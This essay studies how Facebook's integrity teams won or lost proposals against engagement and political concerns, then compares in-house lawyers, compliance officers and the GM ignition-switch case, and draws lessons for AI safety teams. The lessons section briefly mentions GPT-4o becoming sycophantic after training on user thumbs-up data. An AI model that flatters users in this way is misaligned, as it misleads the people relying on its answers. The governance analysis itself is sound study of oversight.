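Facebook created its integrity teams in 2017 to combat fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts, according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). The Civic Integrity team followed in 2018. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, it grew out of a group that built election-day reminders, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg initially gave it no extra staff.

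Most proposals concerned the News Feed, where an algorithm scores posts and shows each user the highest-scoring ones first. Integrity staff could demote a harmful post by lowering its score, but other teams' boosts could outweigh the demotion. If the algorithm multiplies a post's score by 300 and a demotion then cuts it by 90%, the post still has 30 times its original score.

Staff tested a proposal by changing the feed for a small share of users. The internal Facebook post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a month-long test in countries at risk of violence. The team divided 3% of users into groups, each with a different limit on resharing, for three limits in total, and kept another 1% as a control group. It planned to measure inflammatory posts, misinformation and "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook.

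The integrity teams then had to take significant ranking proposals to a review nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies", where they needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. If the reviewers couldn't agree, Zuckerberg decided.

Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that it addressed a reasonable concern that engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, defended it in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020) as a rigorous way to anticipate unintended uses of new products.

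### Sparing Sharing and Common Ground

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, took over the News Feed integrity team in January 2017. He wanted to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked or shared 1,500 posts affected the algorithm far more than someone who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. His team's proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have limited the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured.

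Horwitz writes in *Broken Code* that the change brought "integrity gains almost across the board" (cited in Barrett 2024, *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook*). The published accounts give no figure for how much use Facebook lost. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief and a former aide to George W. Bush, objected that the change would hurt conservative publishers most. He also reportedly asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared enthusiastically to sell cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with keen followers.

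Zuckerberg listened to the pitch for ten minutes in late 2017. He told the team to launch the change with its weighting cut by 80% and not to bring him anything like it again, so the team lost its chance to come back with better evidence. Uribe left within the year.

Common Ground, a task force that worked on political division in 2017 and 2018, achieved less. Its ideas included moving a heated argument in a parenting group to a temporary subgroup, and recommending a wider range of groups to users. The task force described some of its proposals as "antigrowth" and said they required Facebook to "take a moral stance". Kaplan called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", and The Verge (2018) reported that Facebook had shelved the project over concerns about engagement.

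Chris Cox, the chief product officer, championed this work but lost most of the disputes over it. In September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Cox left several months later, the task force disbanded, and the remaining integrity staff had no senior advocate. They did have some successes, such as penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. Rosen accused the Journal of ignoring dozens of other changes, some of which he said had cost Facebook revenue.

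### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Staff trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad, then demoted those posts. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that this reduced objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often.

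The team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left a larger number of objectionable posts in the feed, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version. No executive had to reject the stronger demotion. The team wrote in its summary that the drop in sessions had "motivated us to try a different approach", so staff had learned what their bosses would accept.

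Two other tools ran into political objections, according to Roose and colleagues. "Correct the record" would have told users when they had interacted with false news, but policy executives vetoed its expansion beyond Covid-19 because they feared it would mostly notify people who shared stories from right-wing sites. A second tool demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves. Facebook limited it to groups. Rosen denied that politics or a loss of usage had decided either case. He said the first tool worked less well than hoped, and that the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse. The risk of sabotage is a serious design flaw, whatever else influenced the decision.

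### Limits on predicted resharing

In 2018 Facebook redesigned the feed to promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Under its points system, a like counted as one, an emoji reaction as five and a significant comment or reshare as 30, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. The algorithm also predicted how much interaction a post would cause as people passed it along. In simplified form, the value it gave a post was:

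V = γ₁ × upstream + γ₂ × downstream

A post's upstream value comes from the viewer's own likely response, and its downstream value comes from later responses by people further along the chain of reshares. Integrity staff proposed no longer counting downstream value, because posts that spread through long chains of reshares were more likely to be false or inflammatory.

Early tests on posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to everything. She told colleagues in April that he was open to testing, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

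Some of the opposition was technical. A data scientist who was leaving the company in December 2020 criticised the method in notes included in Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*. If the company wants to maximise engagement − β × prevalence, where prevalence is how much harmful content people see and β is how much engagement the company would give up to reduce it, it should demote posts according to how harmful they are. Cutting γ₂ for every post also demotes harmless ones, so the company removes less harm for the same loss of engagement.

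That argument depends on software being able to recognise harmful posts. The *Big Levers* team replied, in effect, that its classifiers covered many dangerous countries poorly, but that limits on deep resharing had worked in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia without anyone having to judge individual posts.

The data scientist's other objection is harder to answer. Facebook still judged experiments by total engagement, including downstream engagement. An engineer who found a new signal that promoted the same posts would therefore get good results and could launch it, unintentionally undoing the protection.

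### The angry reaction

Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, and staff soon warned that this could reward posts that made people angry. The company cut the value to four likes in 2018. By 2019, its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*).

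Staff proposed twice that year to reduce the weight of angry reactions, and failed both times. One employee wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. The caution had some basis, since anger can also drive protests against corrupt governments. But the existing weights weren't neutral either, because they multiplied the influence of every angry click.

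In 2020, further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their posts. Facebook first cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half times that of a like, then cut the weight of angry reactions to zero in September. After that, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

The number of clicks helps explain why the change didn't hurt growth. Each week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times and "like" 63 billion times. Even when each angry reaction counted as much as five likes, angry reactions added only about 3% to the points from likes, but they were concentrated on bad posts. The Cato Institute defended the original weights, arguing that rarer reactions are a stronger sign of interest and noting that "love" was far more common than "angry". That explains why Facebook chose the weights, but not why it kept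 them after the 2019 findings.

### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook prepared "break glass" measures for a disputed US election. Days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score of news publishers' quality. Posts from CNN and NPR became more visible, and those from partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less so. Employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay, but Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make it permanent.

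Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, reports 63 emergency feed changes that year and describes some of them from a leaked congressional memo. One measure reduced the distribution of likely hate speech or incitement in proportion to the software's confidence, so a post the software judged 40% likely to break the rules lost 40% of its distribution. Internal messages suggest the measure was highly effective. Facebook ended it in early December and brought it back after the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

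As many as 22 measures ended at some point after the election, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Haugen said Facebook had gone back to putting growth before safety. Facebook told Fortune (2021) that it had followed signals from the platform, and that when those signals changed, "so did the measures". Facebook kept a few, including a rule against recommending groups less than 21 days old. It dropped other limits on groups after a study found that they reduced harm but greatly slowed the groups' growth.

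A temporary measure is easier to approve because nobody has to accept the lost growth for long. Being temporary also makes it easy to remove, and at Facebook the people who wanted to keep the measures had to argue for them again.

### The end of Civic Integrity

In early December 2020, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity and moved its roughly 300 staff into a larger organisation under Rosen. Heath, who saw the internal memos, reported in The Information that the team's leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expected to look for another job in the company. According to Nieman Lab, former employees told reporters that managers had grown tired of the team's criticism.

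Moving specialists into a central group can give them more influence over ordinary products, and the move alone doesn't show that Facebook abandoned their work. But Facebook made the move while false claims about the election were still spreading, and staff who had worked together for years lost their team and its leader. Haugen told Congress that the move felt like a betrayal. She contacted Horwitz on the day of the announcement, as she recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, and Facebook went on to face much more criticism.

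Chakrabarti later criticized the company publicly too. In an August 2022 post quoted in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, he called the lack of temporary ranking changes in its midterm-election plans "a big step backwards from 2020".

### Why some changes passed

| Change | Effect on use | Main obstacle | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparing Sharing | No public figure | Effect on conservative publishers | Launched at a fifth of its planned strength |
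| Common Ground | Staff expected a loss | Lost use and charges of paternalism | Largely shelved |
| Strong demotion of "bad for the world" posts | Fewer sessions | Lost use | The team replaced it |
| Weaker demotion of the same posts | No loss | None reported | Launched |
| Resharing limit for politics and health | No public figure | None reported | Launched |
| Resharing limit for all posts | Possible loss of MSI | Zuckerberg's condition on MSI | Not launched widely in 2020 |
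| No weight for angry reactions | No loss | Reluctance to rank emotions | Launched after two failures |
| Emergency election measures | Varied | Expected to be temporary | Launched, many later withdrawn |

Lost engagement was the most consistent obstacle. Zuckerberg's condition for the resharing limit amounted to setting β close to zero, meaning he would accept less harm only if engagement barely fell. The changes often reduced engagement by tenths of a percent, according to Penguin Random House's summary of *Broken Code*. Facebook's revenue was $86 billion in 2020. If revenue fell in line with engagement, a 0.2% loss would cost $172 million a year, and ten such changes would cost $1.7 billion. An executive who expects many proposals therefore has a reason to resist even those that would reduce engagement only slightly.

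Executives did accept some losses. Zuckerberg expected the 2018 redesign to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, though he also wanted to halt a decline in comments and posts. According to the Shorenstein Center, Project Daisy, which let users hide like counts on posts, hurt commercial metrics but helped teenagers' well-being. The company dropped it on Facebook but launched it on Instagram, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics liked it.

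Facebook could reject a change for political reasons even if its effect on growth was acceptable. In 2019 Facebook decided against reducing low-quality news because of "perceived anti-conservative bias", according to an internal post described by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*. In July 2020, executives rejected changes to group recommendations partly because affected pages might accuse Facebook of bias before the election. Facebook has denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any one party.

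Fear of political trouble could also produce a bigger change than the integrity teams had sought. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board, tired of complaints about bias and censorship, chose the most drastic of the options they were offered and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to a Journal article quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*.

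Better evidence helped mainly by showing that a change, or a modified version of it, would reduce growth only slightly. In the angry-reaction case, the evidence of harm was already strong in 2019. The new findings in 2020 were about users disliking the product, which made the proposal look more like an ordinary improvement than a moral judgement. Emergencies also helped, but only briefly.

The teams were also at a disadvantage because an experiment can detect a fall in sessions within weeks, while any benefit from greater trust or a calmer public debate may take years to appear. Haugen said that data scientists could be discouraged from working on improvements that wouldn't show results within three to six months.

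### Would the changes have altered anyone's views?

Meta, Facebook's parent company, argues that critics exaggerate its feed's effect on politics. In a memo, the company points out that polarisation began rising in the United States decades before social media, and has fallen in some countries where many people use it.

Published experiments give this argument some support. Researchers worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 election. One experiment removed every reshared post, a far more drastic step than the integrity teams had proposed. Another showed posts in chronological order, and one more reduced posts from like-minded sources by a third, as The Verge reported. The changes altered what people saw but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes, according to results published in 2023. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in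 2020* (July 2026) found the same after an experiment that ran for several months and cut exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70%.

Critics have challenged both the experiments and the conclusions Meta draws from them. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, five social scientists objected that one of the 2023 studies had ignored Facebook's emergency measures. If those measures had temporarily improved the ordinary feed, the comparison would understate the harm the feed usually did. The researchers stood by their results, but said the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) says the newer study is valuable because only a platform can run such an experiment, but that its details are less reassuring than the headline. The newer study found that exposure was concentrated among relatively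 few users, so an average over all users could hide a large effect on those few.

The experiments also couldn't test whether the algorithm changed what political parties posted, which worried many of Facebook's own researchers. In 2019, they reported that one Polish party had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. A party won't return to its old mix just because an experiment includes a few thousand of its readers. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* likewise says the studies can't show long-term effects on publishers and politicians.

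Brookings' *How tech platforms fuel U.S. political polarization* reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that platforms probably aren't the root cause of polarisation but do make it worse. The integrity teams therefore had good evidence that they could reduce harmful posts, but much less evidence that this would change anyone's mind. Executives could fairly have asked for more proof before giving up revenue, but in most of the recorded disputes they argued instead about people using Facebook less and about accusations of bias.

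### Lessons for AI developers

AI developers also train products on signals of what users like, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up data that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Their safety teams should try to influence the measure that decides launches before they argue over individual changes. If that measure still rewards a behaviour that safety staff have removed, other teams will keep finding new ways to produce it. It would also help to agree on something like β in advance, by asking executives how much product use they would give up for a given reduction in harm.

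A safety team should also offer several versions of a protection, from weaker to stronger, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. The team that worked on "bad for the world" posts got a change approved this way. A safety team should still show executives the stronger versions even if it expects a refusal, so that the executives have to decide and there is a record if the harm gets worse. If a protection is temporary, the company should write down the conditions for removing it.

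The departing data scientist wanted a firewall between staff who set content rules and government-relations staff, who "commonly veto launches which have significant negative impacts on politically sensitive actors". Facebook replied that it sought advice from many departments, and one colleague feared that politicians would retaliate if there were a firewall. AI developers lobby governments too, so the same conflict could arise over, for example, how a chatbot answers questions about a president. Government-relations staff can warn about the consequences of a decision without having a vote on it.

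Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Ranking decides whose posts get seen, so almost any change takes attention away from somebody, while no political party objects when a filter blocks instructions for making a weapon. Facebook sold its users' attention to advertisers, but many AI customers pay for completed work and may value a more trustworthy model more. A company that sells a companion chatbot, however, has incentives closer to Facebook's.

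The biggest difference between Facebook and an AI developer is what each can learn by experiment. Facebook could try a change on 1% of users, count the harmful posts and reverse it the next day. An AI developer can't test protections against catastrophes that way, so its safety team will often have to propose protections that slow growth with weaker evidence than Facebook's teams had, and even that evidence was rarely enough. For the most severe dangers, it is safer for the company to commit to a protection in its safety framework before anyone knows how much it will slow growth.

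## Advising managers you may have to stop: lawyers and compliance officers

Facebook's executives could reject an integrity team's proposal without breaking any rule. A lawyer who tells the same executives that a plan is illegal is harder to ignore. But company lawyers spend much of their time helping managers carry out their plans, and they rely on those managers for information and often for their careers. Safety staff who help product teams and sometimes have to oppose them are in a similar position.

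### Partner and guardian

In *Caught in the Middle* (2007), Ben Heineman, former general counsel (chief lawyer) of General Electric, describes two roles a general counsel has to combine. As a partner, the lawyer helps managers reach their goals faster, for example by negotiating deals and simplifying contracts. As a guardian, the lawyer protects the company's integrity and reputation, if necessary against its own managers.

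Heineman found that executives at General Electric welcomed lawyers who helped them get things done, and then wanted those lawyers' views on wider business questions. In *The Inside Counsel Revolution* (2016), he argues that a lawyer acting as a guardian has to attend the meetings on strategy, budgets, deals and new products. A lawyer who always says no stops being invited and hears about plans too late.

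A lawyer who only wants to please managers keeps being invited to discussions but contributes nothing useful. In 2006, investigators working for Hewlett-Packard got private records by pretending to be other people, a practice called pretexting, to trace leaks from the board. The company's general counsel came across the issue many times but had no effect on it. In Heineman's view, she was incurious about whether pretexting was legal.

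If a plan was plainly illegal, such as dividing a market with a competitor, Heineman said no. Most hard cases were less clear. For those, he offered several lawful options with different legal, ethical and reputational risks, then recommended one and defended it.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks inside lawyers will ultimately fail as guardians because business leaders can punish them. Heineman replies that this depends on the company's leaders. If the chief executive and the board are both good, a brave lawyer can both advise managers and stop them when necessary. If only the board is good, the lawyer can go to the directors but will probably have to leave afterwards. If both are bad, the lawyer may have to resign and give up unvested shares. Heineman admits Coffee might say that he has defined the problem away. That objection would be fair, because the arrangement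 works best in companies with good leaders, which have the least need for a guardian.

Heineman suggests ways to make the lawyer less dependent on one boss. Directors should interview the final candidate for general counsel, oversee the role's pay and job security, and regularly meet the general counsel alone. The regular schedule matters because a chief executive may see a specially requested meeting as disloyalty.

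### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Heineman describes his own profession at its best. In the 1990s, Nelson and Nielsen interviewed 42 lawyers at 22 large US corporations about what they actually did, along with 12 managers at a financial company they call Alphacorp. *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000) sorts the lawyers into three types.

| Type | How the lawyer works | Share of the 42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
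| Cop | Gives only legal advice, checks compliance and is willing to go over a manager's head | 17% |
| Counsel | Mostly gives legal advice, with some business and ethical judgement | 50% |
| Entrepreneur | Advises on business decisions and promotes the law as a source of profit | 33% |

"Counsel" was the default for anyone who didn't clearly fit another type, so the size of that group partly reflects the classification method. The same lawyer might also play different roles on different days.

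Several lawyers confirmed that managers avoid lawyers who act like cops. One said that if his department did this, managers would go elsewhere or "operate in the dark without lawyers". Others complained of forum shopping, in which a manager takes a problem to whichever lawyer is least likely to object. For example, an Alphacorp manager wanted a subsidiary with a much tougher image than its wholesome parent company. Earlier legal advice had suggested this wasn't possible, but he went to a lawyer known for "empowering" solutions, who found a way to do it.

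Eighteen of the 42 lawyers said they marketed their services to colleagues, and 13 of those acknowledged that this changed the way they gave advice. So nearly a third of the sample adjusted their advice partly to keep managers asking for it.

Half the lawyers said managers usually made the final decision about a legal risk. Ten of the 11 lawyers who belonged to top management said they made that decision themselves, compared with 35% of the rest. But the senior group contained the same mix of types as the whole sample, so promotion gave lawyers more authority without making them more likely to be cops. Almost all the lawyers could imagine going over a manager's head to stop a deal, but few could remember doing it. The interviews don't show whether they rarely needed to or rarely dared to.

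Lawyers and compliance officers who worked closely with managers sometimes helped the better side win. One Alphacorp manager thought the company should tell another business that it was also negotiating with someone else, but the subsidiary's president said no. The manager then went to a lawyer, who included the point in a memo on related matters. The company eventually disclosed the talks, though no law required it to.

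The sample wasn't random, and most of the evidence is what lawyers said about themselves. The interviews also took place before the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, which led to changes in the law.

### What stands behind a lawyer's refusal

An accountant at Alphacorp told Nelson and Nielsen that executives tended to back off when a lawyer raised a legal problem but would argue with an accountant's interpretation. A safety researcher's position is closer to the accountant's, or weaker, because accountants have agreed standards to cite.

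A lawyer who helps a client commit fraud may also lose their licence for good, so agreeing to a bad plan can endanger their career as much as refusing. AI safety researchers don't need a licence, and no professional body will punish one who approves a model that should have failed.

A company lawyer's duty is to the company, even when a manager asks for the advice. Heineman says senior executives may understand this in theory but tend to assume the company's interests match their own. A safety researcher can also tell a manager "I work for the company, not for you", but no code of conduct imposes that duty on safety researchers.

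US law requires some lawyers to report serious problems upward. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other frauds. *Standards of Professional Conduct Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Fine, Goldstein and colleagues, 2002) explains the two steps in section 307 of the Act. A lawyer who sees evidence of a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or something similar must first tell the chief legal officer or the chief executive. If that person doesn't respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the whole board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, put section 307 into effect with its *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) and can discipline lawyers who break the rules.

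The duty makes it easier for a lawyer to speak up, because they can tell an angry manager that the law requires it. Moser and Keller (2004) point out in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* that the duty wasn't a radical change, since it mostly matched state ethics rules. It applies only to lawyers who represent the company before the SEC, and only to violations of certain laws.

At General Electric, Heineman went much further, expecting all the company's lawyers worldwide to report ethical, commercial and reputational worries as well as legal ones. Lawyers who repeatedly failed to do so could lose pay, and he considered this grounds for dismissal, though he never had to fire anyone for it. He also tried not to punish people for reporting concerns to him. If an issue had to go to the chief executive, he first gave the division's lawyer and its business leader a short time to raise it themselves.

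California's SB 53 gives some legal protection to certain employees, including AI safety staff, who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But a right to report is weaker than a duty to report, because the employee still has to choose to cause trouble.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had licensed lawyers with a duty to the company, yet some of them saw evidence of a deadly fault for years without getting it to senior leaders.

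The fault was in the ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other cars. A driver's knee or a bump in the road could turn the key out of position while the car was moving. The car then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash. When GM recalled the cars in 2014, it linked the switch to at least 13 deaths. Its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

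GM's board asked Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014) summarised his findings for the Senate. A single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. Other engineers knew that it caused stalls, but they didn't realise that a stall also disabled the airbags, so they didn't treat it as a safety problem. Committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth the cost. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why newer cars with supposedly identical switches had so many fewer of these accidents.

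GM's lawyers began to see claims connected with the switch in early 2006, according to ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, an article for in-house lawyers. Some of these lawyers sat on the committees that decided which cases to settle. By 2011, GM staff knew that airbags were repeatedly failing to open in Cobalts and that the switch might be the cause. GM's outside lawyers warned that a court might award punitive damages because the company had left the problem for so long. William Kemp, whom the Valukas report called GM's most trusted safety lawyer, was among those who knew about the emerging problem, according to Claims Journal's *Plaintiff Lawyers Review GM Report Looking to Bolster Negligence Suits* (2014).

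In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took apart old and new ignition switches from the Cobalt and showed that they differed. GM took another ten months to recall the car. Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel, testified that he first heard of the defect in the first week of February 2014 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2015).

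Some of GM's lawyers did ask why the company hadn't ordered a recall. Colleagues told them that the engineers were "acutely aware" of the issue and doing everything they could, according to an account of the report in Jotwell, a legal journal. One junior lawyer got the "vibe" that the legal staff had done all they could. Nobody seems to have asked who was responsible for the engineers' work or when it would be finished.

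The lawyers also disagreed about whether their job was to look for patterns that might show a safety problem or to value claims. GM's written procedure for raising concerns covered violations of law. Valukas relied on interviews to conclude that it also covered safety, so a lawyer who followed the document could have concluded that it didn't apply to safety concerns. Section 307 probably wouldn't have helped either, since a dangerous switch isn't in itself a violation of securities law.

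*A Failure to Start* adds that junior lawyers don't want to raise false alarms, and that telling a committee can make people feel they have done their duty. GM's senior lawyers were also busy with the company's bankruptcy for part of the time. It would have taken courage to interrupt them with what looked like an ordinary recall question.

The article is less convincing when it argues that the lawyers couldn't have spotted a pattern. It gives an illustrative series of yearly claims, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12, and suggests that the rise might be chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, claims would rise that steeply only about once in 200 times. But a carmaker gets claims about hundreds of parts, so it should expect one or two false alarms like this by chance. Claims can also rise because lawyers hear that someone else has won a settlement. These are good reasons not to order a recall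 on the numbers alone, but people were dying in these cars, and checking a false alarm might take an engineer a week.

Others thought Valukas had been too gentle. His firm was investigating an existing client. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety accused him of ignoring 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to regulators. Valukas found incompetence and neglect rather than a deliberate cover-up, but lawyers for one victim's family said internal documents contradicted this, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*.

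GM dismissed 15 people, including a senior product-liability lawyer. Millikin kept his job, which Senator Claire McCaskill said she couldn't understand. He told her committee that he would personally review every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled it or went to trial, and would look for unanswered engineering questions. That is a good rule because a settlement can be small even when the fault behind it is deadly. He also appointed a senior lawyer to advise GM's new head of vehicle safety and report directly to Millikin.

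### Does a lawyer's approval change behaviour?

There is better statistical evidence on a narrower question, whether a general counsel can stop executives from profiting on inside information. Many companies restrict when executives and directors may trade the company's shares, for example just before announcing results. *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor, 2011) found that some trades still happen in those periods and are generally more profitable than trades at other times. Where the general counsel had to approve a trade, insiders' profits were substantially lower, and their trades revealed less about the company's future performance.

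This suggests that a required approval can do more than a written restriction. But companies choose whether to require approval, and those that do may have more scrupulous executives to begin with. Refusing a share trade is also much easier than refusing a launch, because it disappoints one person and costs the company nothing.

High pay, however, may weaken lawyers' oversight. *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) found that companies with highly paid general counsel had more aggressive accounting and lower-quality financial reports. High pay might make lawyers reluctant to object, or companies with aggressive accounting might simply pay all their top people more. Either way, the finding is a reason not to assume that higher pay and a grander title will make a safety chief a stronger gatekeeper.

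### Should compliance be separate from the legal department?

Compliance officers check that a company follows the law and its own rules. In some companies they report to the general counsel, and in others the general counsel does both jobs. One of the lawyers in Nelson and Nielsen's study was also his bank's chief compliance officer, which took about a fifth of his time. He spent more time advising senior managers. As an example of that work, he described how he would persuade regulators that a suspected violation wasn't one, whereas a compliance officer should want to know whether it was.

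People who favour separation argue that a lawyer's instinct is to defend the company, while compliance staff need to find problems and fix them. GM's experience gives this argument some support. A number of its employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Having no notes may help a company in court, but it makes it harder for the next investigator to learn what the engineers knew.

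The main argument for combining legal and compliance is that it gives compliance more influence, since the general counsel is usually present when executives make decisions and a separate compliance chief may not be. Lawyers can also keep some internal investigations confidential, which may encourage people to speak frankly. However, the US health department's inspector general recommended in 2023 guidance that compliance officers neither lead the legal department nor report to it.

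The US Justice Department doesn't insist on either arrangement. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, last revised in 2024, lists questions for prosecutors deciding how to treat a company accused of a crime. The questions cover where compliance staff sit in the company and why it chose that structure, whether those staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers are present. They also cover who sets compliance officers' pay and whether the officers have enough money and data.

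Prosecutors also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns. Any AI developer could ask its safety team the same question about its releases, and the answer would depend more on past decisions than on the organisation chart. These questions come from prosecutors' experience, which doesn't prove that companies with good answers commit fewer crimes.

### What a safety team can copy

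Lawyers who work inside a business unit hear about problems earlier, according to Nelson and Nielsen, but they face more pressure to agree with their colleagues. Lawyers in a central department are freer to disagree but may have to chase managers for information. Heineman's solution was to place lawyers in the divisions while keeping a major say in their pay and promotion. A safety team could do the same by having its staff join product teams at the planning stage while the head of safety decides their bonuses. The head of safety should also assign the reviewers, so that product managers can't choose lenient ones.

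When staff refuse something, they should usually offer a safer way to do it. Suppose a product team wants an AI assistant to pay bills without asking the user each time. A reviewer could suggest allowing payments only to companies the user has paid before, or requiring approval above a monthly limit, and recommend one. That takes more work than saying no, and the reviewer has to understand the product well enough to know which options are realistic. If no version is safe, the reviewer should say so plainly, as Heineman did about dividing markets, rather than invent a weak compromise to seem helpful.

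The team also needs to agree with executives, before any dispute, on what staff must escalate. GM's experience suggests defining this by the kind of harm, not by how certain someone is. For example, staff might have to escalate any credible report of a death or serious injury, and any known safety problem still open after its deadline. The rule should explicitly cover dangers that break no law, so that staff can raise an issue without accusing anyone. Giving the product team a short time to raise it first would preserve some goodwill.

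Senior people have to make escalation feel normal, because junior researchers will notice how they treat the first person who tries it. *A Failure to Start* recommends regular meetings or meals between senior and junior lawyers for this reason. The head of safety could likewise meet the board alone every quarter, whether or not anything is wrong.

The protection of a licence is harder to replace. Heineman has argued that in-house lawyers must be ready to quit or be fired, even if they forfeit millions of dollars in stock options, according to Delaware Litigation (2016). A company that wants to hear bad news shouldn't make reporting it that expensive. It could let the head of safety keep vesting shares if dismissed after reporting to the board, much as Heineman wanted directors to protect a general counsel's finances.

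## When teams work around the review

A head of safety with secure pay and a direct line to the board still can't review a launch that nobody tells them about. Some launches miss review because a product team honestly misjudged the risk tier. In other cases, the team knew or suspected that it should ask for a review and decided not to.

### What a team gains by not asking

Suppose each day of delay costs a product team c, a review takes D days, and reviewers refuse a launch worth V with probability r. If the team skips the review, somebody catches it with probability p, and being caught costs it F. A team that thinks only of its own interests will skip the review when:

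cD + rV > pF

In an invented example, each day of delay costs a team $50,000, review takes 15 days, and a $10 million launch has a 5% chance of being refused. Going through review then costs the team $1.25 million on average. If the company catches one bypass in ten, the penalty for a bypass would have to exceed $12.5 million to make review the less expensive choice. Cutting the review to three days would lower that penalty to $6.5 million. If review still took 15 days but the company caught one bypass in five, the penalty would fall to $6.25 million.

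Managers personally feel only a fraction of these sums, and most people follow rules for reasons other than fear of penalties. But the calculation shows why making the gate stricter can lead more launches to skip review, even if the people involved haven't changed. It also shows why the most dangerous launches may be the most likely to skip it, since their teams expect a refusal.

### How bypasses show up in records

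Few teams openly refuse a review. They are more likely to avoid it in ways that look like ordinary work, so each sign in the table below also has an innocent explanation.

| Form of bypass | Sign in the company's records | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitting too late to stop | Review requests arrive after the team has announced a date | Plans changed at the last minute |
| Calling a launch a test or a minor update | "Tests" have no end date and keep gaining users | A real test went well |
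| Splitting a launch into small parts | One product gets several exempt changes within weeks | The team always works in small steps |
| Using a partner's or another unit's channel | Customers are using a model that has no launch record at its developer | Each side thought the other had asked |
| Staying in internal deployment | Staff use grows for months and nobody applies for release | The product isn't ready for customers |
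| Keeping concerns out of writing | Reviews of risky launches record no disagreement | Nobody disagreed |

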